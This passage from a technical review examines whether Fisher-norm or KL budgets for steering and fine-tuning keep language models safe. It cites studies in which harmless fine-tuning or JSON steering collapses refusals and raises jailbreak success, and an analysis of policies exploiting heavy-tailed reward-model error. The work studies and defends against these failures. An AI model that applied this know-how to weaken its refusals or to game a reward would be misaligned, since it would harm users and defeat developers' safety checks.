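| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 3,984 | 1,543 | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| | GSM8K | 1,080 | 536 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 3,554 | 2,353 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
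| | GSM8K | 2,610 | 850 | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 4,508 | 2,222 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| | GSM8K | 1,530 | 830 | 96.5% | 96.4% |

The same budget shortened the reasoning in every case without a real loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that a budget transfers between models better than a coefficient does. Azizi and colleagues also tried a range of coefficients on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the value from their formula was close to the point where accuracy on MATH500 began to fall. One such match could easily be luck, particularly since the experimenter also chooses the budget, but the same result on the other models would be good evidence that the budget finds the right size.

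The derivation's guarantee doesn't hold for the procedure. The procedure uses the median value of a over 50 activations, so about half of them are more sensitive than the median implies, although the limit is loose and this may compensate. The derivation also covers a change to only one activation, whereas the method steers every generated token and attention carries the earlier changes forward. An average unsteered response from the Llama model on GSM8K has 2,610 tokens, so even 0.001 nats per token would add up to 2.6 nats. This accumulation may explain how such a small budget can shorten the reasoning by two thirds.

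### Measuring the KL directly

An experimenter who wants a KL of ε for a fixed direction can find the coefficient by bisection, running the upper layers at each trial and computing the KL between the old and new predictions. For a token with probability 0.01 and a target KL of 0.1 nats, the Fisher formula gives a logit increase of 4.5, which actually produces a KL of 0.59 nats. The correct increase is about 2.7. Starting from the interval between 0 and 4.5, bisection finds it to within 0.01 in nine trials.

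Bisection works for large steps and needs no derivatives. It also works to some extent when the KL has plateaus. If the KL jumps past the budget at the edge of a plateau, the search converges on that edge, and the experimenter can use the coefficient just below it. If the KL rises and falls as α grows, bisection may miss a smaller coefficient that also exceeds the budget. To set one coefficient for many prompts, the experimenter can bisect on their average or largest KL.

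The Fisher norm's main advantage here is speed. Computing vᵀGv for one vector takes one derivative pass, and measuring the KL at one very small step gives nearly the same number. Either takes less compute than nine trials of bisection, which matters if α has to change at every generated token. A low-rank form of G can also score thousands of candidate vectors on one prompt without running the model again. For a single vector that will be used many times, the extra compute for bisection is negligible.

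A sensible compromise is to use the formula for a first guess at the size and then check the actual KL divergence, as trust-region policy optimisation does when updating weights. Picozzi also used the measured KL to limit each step on longer steering paths.

### Which experiments test size

Much of the evidence for Fisher steering comes from comparisons at matched effect, which remove differences in size on purpose.

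| Study | What set the size | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, middle layers | Search for a target concept probability | Direction |
| Park and colleagues, last hidden state | Steps until the concept was probable enough | Direction |
| Picozzi, steering and fact editing | Search for a target change in the objective | Direction |
| Picozzi, small steps and feature ablations | A small fixed step, or the feature's own activation | Accuracy of the predicted KL |
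| Entesari and colleagues, steering towards a reward | A penalty that also changes the direction | Direction and size together |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | A target cosine, with or without a change in length | Size in Euclidean terms |
| Azizi and colleagues | An upper limit on KL | Size, against a range of coefficients on one model |
| Schulman and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A KL budget or a constant multiplier | Size, for updates to weights |

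Of the experiments here, only the robot experiments by Schulman and colleagues compare a KL budget with a tuned constant along the same kind of direction. The budget did much better, but the method also checked the actual KL after each step and changed weights during training. The main evidence for setting steering strength with the Fisher norm is therefore that its predictions are accurate for small steps, but useful steering often needs large ones.

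A direct test would compare five ways of setting the size of ordinary steering vectors: a fixed coefficient, a fraction of the activation's length, an angle, a Fisher budget and a measured KL. The experimenter would tune each rule once, on the same few prompts at one layer, so that all five have the same average effect on behaviour, then apply each rule unchanged to new prompts, other layers and other models. The most predictable rule would be the one whose effect varies least across these new settings. If the Fisher budget did no better than a fraction of the activation's length, its extra computation would be hard to justify for this purpose.

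## Whether less output change means safer change

We can forecast how much an intervention will change a model's output without knowing whether the change will do harm, so a predictable intervention isn't necessarily safe. Keeping the KL divergence small helps with safety because a model whose predictions have barely changed must behave much as it did before. How much it helps depends on how tight the limit on divergence is, which prompts it covers and the intervention's objective.

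### What a KL budget guarantees

Under Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two distributions is K nats, no event's probability can differ between them by more than √(K/2). The event can be anything that depends on the output, such as a refusal or a harmful answer. The inequality applies to the actual KL, so a Fisher estimate of the KL gives a reliable limit only for steps small enough that the quadratic approximation is accurate.

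KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a small limit per token can still allow a large divergence over a long answer.

| KL per token (nats) | Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Largest possible change in any event's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.00004 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | No limit |

At 2 nats or more, the inequality places no limit on the change. The steering that Entesari and colleagues optimised for reward ended at 47.5 nats, far above that threshold.

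A change of 0.1 is also a lot for an event that starts out rare. We can get a tighter limit by treating the output as having two outcomes, the event and its absence, because merging outcomes never increases the KL. If the event's probability goes from p to p′, then

p log(p/p′) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) ≤ K

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of some type of request. A budget of 0.02 nats for the whole response allows that rate to rise to 2.4%. This is tighter than the 10.1% bound from Pinsker's inequality, but still a 24-fold increase. Ruling out a doubling would require a budget of about 0.0003 nats.

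### Rare prompts and the choice of reference set

An average over reference prompts can hide a large change on a rare one, as with the memorised passages described earlier. A KL of 5 nats on one prompt in 100,000 adds 0.00005 nats to the average, which is 1/400 of a budget of 0.02. A random sample of 1,000 reference prompts has a 99% chance of containing no prompt of that type, and Picozzi used only four reference prompts for each reusable update. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the prompts on which a model fails, however rare those are in ordinary use.

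Reference prompts don't have to resemble ordinary use. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a set of separate skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical advice, and measures each skill by the average log-probability of ideal responses to that skill's own prompts. If the original model already produces ideal responses with the right probabilities, the loss of skill after fine-tuning is the average of log π₀ − log π over responses drawn from the original model, where π₀ and π are the old and new probabilities. This average is exactly the KL divergence on the skill's prompts. No real model is ideal in this sense, but the result suggests giving each skill its own Fisher matrix and budget for output change. A 5-nat change on harmful requests would then exceed the budget for refusals, however rare such requests are.

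Separate budgets still protect only the behaviours that someone thought to include. Ikram and colleagues call their reference dataset a proxy for the abilities they want to preserve. Their edits lowered scores by less than 1% on average across five benchmarks, which include a test of truthfulness but no test of refusals.

### Harmful and harmless changes with the same KL

Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time, and with "Unfortunately" and "Sure" 5% of the time each. Moving 10 percentage points from "Sorry" to either of the other words produces the same KL divergence, 0.051 nats. The move to "Unfortunately" does no harm, but the move to "Sure" triples the chance that the model starts to comply.

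A strict enough budget limits both changes, but it also rules out many harmless ones. An alternative is to weight the Fisher matrix by harm. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) does this for elastic weight consolidation by dividing each sample's contribution to the Fisher diagonal by 1 plus its safety cost. A sample with a cost of 9 counts a tenth as much as one with no cost. The penalty then protects the weights behind safe behaviour and leaves training freer to change those behind safety violations. The method is for reinforcement learning agents that receive an explicit safety cost, so a language model would need another source of costs, such as a classifier of harmful responses.

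Another option is to constrain a safety score directly. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the Fisher step (0.01, 0.99) greatly changed a score that depends only on the second coordinate. If that score measured refusals, keeping it fixed would require the step (1, 0), which would change the output by 50 nats, 101 times as much as the Fisher step. The two steps can therefore be nearly perpendicular, and a developer has to decide whether limiting output change or preserving refusals matters more. The Fisher metric doesn't determine which to prioritize.

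### Changes that build up over a response

Next-token measurements can miss effects that develop over a long answer, such as the more elaborate or terser responses in the steering experiments. The obvious remedy is to sum the KL divergence over all positions, though for refusals the first few tokens may be enough.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of steered and unsteered models at each token of 125 harmful responses written by another model. The KL was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits a common explanation of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), that the opening words of a response largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. A limit on the KL of those words would catch much of the change, but a limit on the average over the whole response could miss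 it. For example, if the first token has a KL of 2 nats and each of the next 499 has 0.001, the average is about 0.005 nats.

This measurement, like the KL figures for MISVO, used fixed text, so it can't show how far a steered model drifts while writing its own response.

### Precise steps towards a wrong objective

A truthfulness probe might partly detect confident wording. The Fisher step would then make the model sound more confident while barely changing its other predictions, and every KL measurement would look good.

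Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same weakness. It trains a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, and usually adds a KL penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They show that whether the penalty protects against this error depends on how often the error is extremely large.

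Suppose the error in the original model's responses exceeds a large value t with probability 1/t³. This tail is heavy, meaning it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy that produces responses with errors above t with probability 10/t adds at least 10 to the average reward. The table shows how far this policy must move from the original model, compared with the case of a light tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ.

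| Value t that the error exceeds | Share of such responses under the new policy | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the error in the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can gain the same reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, by producing ever rarer responses with ever larger reward errors. Its other responses barely change, so true quality doesn't improve. If the tail is light, any fixed KL budget limits the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

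The danger may be remote for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A bounded reward rules out the problem.

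*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a very unlikely response common more heavily. A fixed limit on this divergence also limits reward inflation for many heavy tails, though the proof requires tails that shrink faster than any power of t. One member of the Rényi family is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average squared relative change in probability. A lemma in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that the new average of any quantity is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root mean square under the original model. If the error in the example is always at least 1, its original average is 1.5 and its root mean square is 1.73. A χ² of 0.04 therefore keeps the new average below 1.77, while a KL of 0.02 nats allowed it to rise by more than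 10.

When every probability changes only slightly, a χ² of 0.04 and a KL of 0.02 nats amount to the same limit, because the Fisher matrix gives the second-order approximation to both. The Fisher norm therefore can't determine which guarantee applies. The two limits differ only when an unlikely response becomes much more common, and the quadratic approximation also fails in that case.

Improving the objective may work better than limiting the change. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. A KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. A KL budget is therefore one way to protect against a flawed objective, but not the only way.

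### KL as a predictor of forgetting

If a small output change preserves old abilities, KL should predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this first on a small image network. They trained it to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit is a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of outputs solve the digit task equally well. Training methods can therefore reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of KL.

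They fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the original predictions to the new ones | 0.96 |
| KL from the new predictions to the original ones | 0.93 |
| Total variation (largest change in any event's probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
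| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean norm | 0.55 |

Actual KL was by far the best predictor. Fisher weighting beat a plain sum of weight changes but only matched the spectral norm, which uses no Fisher information. The Fisher norm should approximate the KL on the old task, so we would expect it to beat the spectral norm. The weights may have moved too far for the quadratic approximation to hold, or the estimate of the Fisher matrix may have been too crude.

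Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL on the new task, not the old one. This is convenient because developers can't list everything a model has learned, but no one has yet explained why it works. The researchers' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they chose training labels for the digits that kept the KL as small as possible. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which had caused the least forgetting until then.

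The link between output change and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71 for a 3-billion-parameter model, using six benchmarks to test its old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, training methods and tasks, so a straight line would explain about a quarter of the variation. In one comparison, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles shifted a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs by 34.9 nats and lowered its scores on other tasks by 0.9 percentage points. Supervised training on multiple-choice questions shifted the same model's outputs by 3.0 nats and lowered its scores by 14.0 points. Comparisons between tasks are rough because whole-response KL depends on response length. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning also made little difference to forgetting in nearly every case.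 *Retaining by Doing* concludes that training on the model's own responses is what protects old abilities.

Low KL is a useful sign that a model has kept its abilities, but not a guarantee. Refusals are a harder test, because they can disappear while other abilities remain.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models extra safety training on 256 examples, until both models refused every request in a harmful set. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions.

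| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers after | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| General knowledge before | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| General knowledge after | 52.5% | 70.9% |

Refusals collapsed in both models. General knowledge fell much less, although Llama's 14-point loss is still substantial. By the two-outcome limit, a rise from 0% to 85.7% requires an average KL of at least 1.9 nats per response on the harmful requests. A much smaller KL budget on those requests would have ruled out this rise, but a budget on ordinary instructions doesn't guarantee that.

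Springer and colleagues use the Fisher matrix for safety prompts to explain the collapse. They argue that safety depends on a few directions in weight space along which small changes strongly affect the model's safe responses. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights at right angles to those directions, but the path can bend towards them as the gradient changes.

For example, let a and b be the changes in two weights. Safe responses depend only on a, which has a Fisher value of 100, and the fine-tuning loss is −b − ab. The gradient for a is zero at the start, so training changes only b at first, but the gradient for a grows as b does. After a short training time t, b is about t and a is about t²/2. The predicted KL on safety prompts is ½ × 100 × (t²/2)², or 12.5t⁴. This equals 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the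 damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast early in training whenever the path bends in this way.

A check at the starting weights would therefore miss the danger. Springer and colleagues conclude that existing methods that project updates away from sensitive directions are also inadequate. Their theorem doesn't fully support this, because in the example, a method that blocked changes to *a* at every step would prevent all the damage. Such a method fails only if the sensitive directions change during training, which is plausible but would need to be tested separately.

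They also tested whether Fisher geometry can identify risky datasets. They fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets, then used a random compression to compute the squared Fisher norm of each weight change on safe responses. With full fine-tuning, this score was higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for harmless data. It missed one set of ordinary instructions that other researchers had found to damage safety, and with LoRA it did not clearly track harm. The score requires a finished fine-tuned model, so a developer could use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training. A useful control would be the Euclidean length of the same weight changes, since a longer change raises the score whatever its direction.

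### Whether safety is sharp or flat

Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate the safety Fisher matrix. The largest eigenvalue in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured total on safety prompts, compared with 27% on science questions. But safety training had reduced the largest eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP rose 11.2-fold on safety prompts and 1.2-fold on science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

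The Fisher matrix is small when the model refuses confidently. If it is computed only once, before fine-tuning, it could therefore make refusals look robust when fine-tuning is about to break them.

The rise in sharpness may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher with refusals as the labels, which automatically grows as refusals become less likely. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the empirical Fisher for its logit grows 2,500-fold, while the true Fisher grows about 25-fold.

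The causal test has a similar limitation. Putting the safe model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But that activation almost completely determines the next token, so the result would be close to 100% wherever in the network the damage began.

There is better evidence that the models still recognised harmful requests. Retraining on ten safety examples was enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. Without retraining, starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model. These results show that much of the damage is easy to reverse, whether or not the Fisher account of it is correct.

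### Using the Fisher matrix to protect refusals

Limiting the update helps when there are few training examples, but less as the number grows. With LoRA, training on 100 harmless examples raised the Llama model's share of harmful answers to only 24.5%, but training on 5,000 raised it to 58.8%.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) adds a Fisher penalty to LoRA. It splits each update into a part along the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix with the largest eigenvalues and a remainder, and penalises the first part by its squared Fisher norm. Further penalties keep the two parts from overlapping. The method reduced the loss of safety behaviour by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning, with little effect on the new task.

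Das and colleagues' formula computes the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task. Its large eigenvalues therefore mark the directions that matter most to that task, which may not be the ones that matter for refusals. They found that updates along these directions lowered refusal accuracy, so the two sets apparently overlap. A Fisher matrix computed on harmful requests, with responses sampled from the safe model, would target refusals directly and let the penalty be interpreted in nats.

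### What ordinary steering does to safety

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can still weaken its refusals. Xiong and colleagues tested two steering vectors on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One made the models more willing to answer harmless questions, and the other made them write in JSON. They then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests.

The compliance vector raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. This is unsurprising, because the vector is the reverse of a direction that separates refusing from complying. The JSON vector is more worrying because it has no obvious connection with safety. In Llama 2 7B, it raised valid JSON from 61% to 74% on formatting tasks, but it also raised harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2 model, 88.75% with JSON steering and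 95% with compliance steering.

Xiong and colleagues suggest including harmful prompts in the data used to build a vector, which reduced the damage in a preliminary test. They also suggest repeating safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

Steering can also strengthen refusals, but it may then make a model refuse harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) limits this by learning an intervention that is almost zero on harmless prompts. In one set of tests, it blocked 94% to 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the attack. The right steering strength varies widely between models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) added a refusal direction to several models. A Gemma model refused about 34% of jailbreaks with a coefficient of 10, while GPT-OSS needed 400 to refuse 53%.

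There is less evidence about truthfulness and general ability. Ordinary Euclidean steering produced the side effects described earlier on general knowledge and on disclosing uncertainty.

### The missing safety comparison

No published experiment seems to compare interventions sized by the Fisher metric with interventions sized by Euclidean distance on safety tests. Picozzi's experiment on steering towards honest answers comes closest, but it compared directions at matched effect and scored prewritten answers. Entesari and colleagues compared penalties on a question-answering reward.

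The JSON vector would be a good starting point, because its benefit is measurable and it is known to make the model less safe. An experimenter could keep its direction fixed and compare three rules for setting its size: a constant coefficient, a Fisher budget for each prompt, and a measured KL for each prompt. They would first tune each rule to give the same share of valid JSON on harmless tasks. They would then measure harmful answers to direct requests, the success of an automated attack with a fixed number of attempts, false refusals, truthfulness and general knowledge, all on responses that the steered models write themselves. With 400 harmful requests and a harmful-answer rate near 11.5%, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points between two rules would be statistically significant, so the test could detect a halving of that rate.

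The two KL rules could change the steering strength in opposite directions on harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues found that steering with the same strength changed the opening tokens most on these requests, so a measured KL budget would reduce the strength there. A Fisher budget might increase it, because the Fisher norm is small when one token has nearly all the probability. In the earlier two-token example, a Fisher budget of 0.02 nats raised a probability from 0.1% to 36%, whereas a measured budget of the same size would stop at 2.4%.

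To test reusable vectors, the experimenter would set one coefficient from a set of reference prompts, first with only harmless prompts and then with harmful requests added. Leaving some types of harm out of the set would show whether the protection extends to harms no one anticipated. To test direction, the experimenter would keep the size rule fixed and compare the ordinary vector with a Fisher direction for the same goal. If two interventions had the same KL on harmful requests but very different rates of harmful answers, KL would be the wrong quantity to limit.
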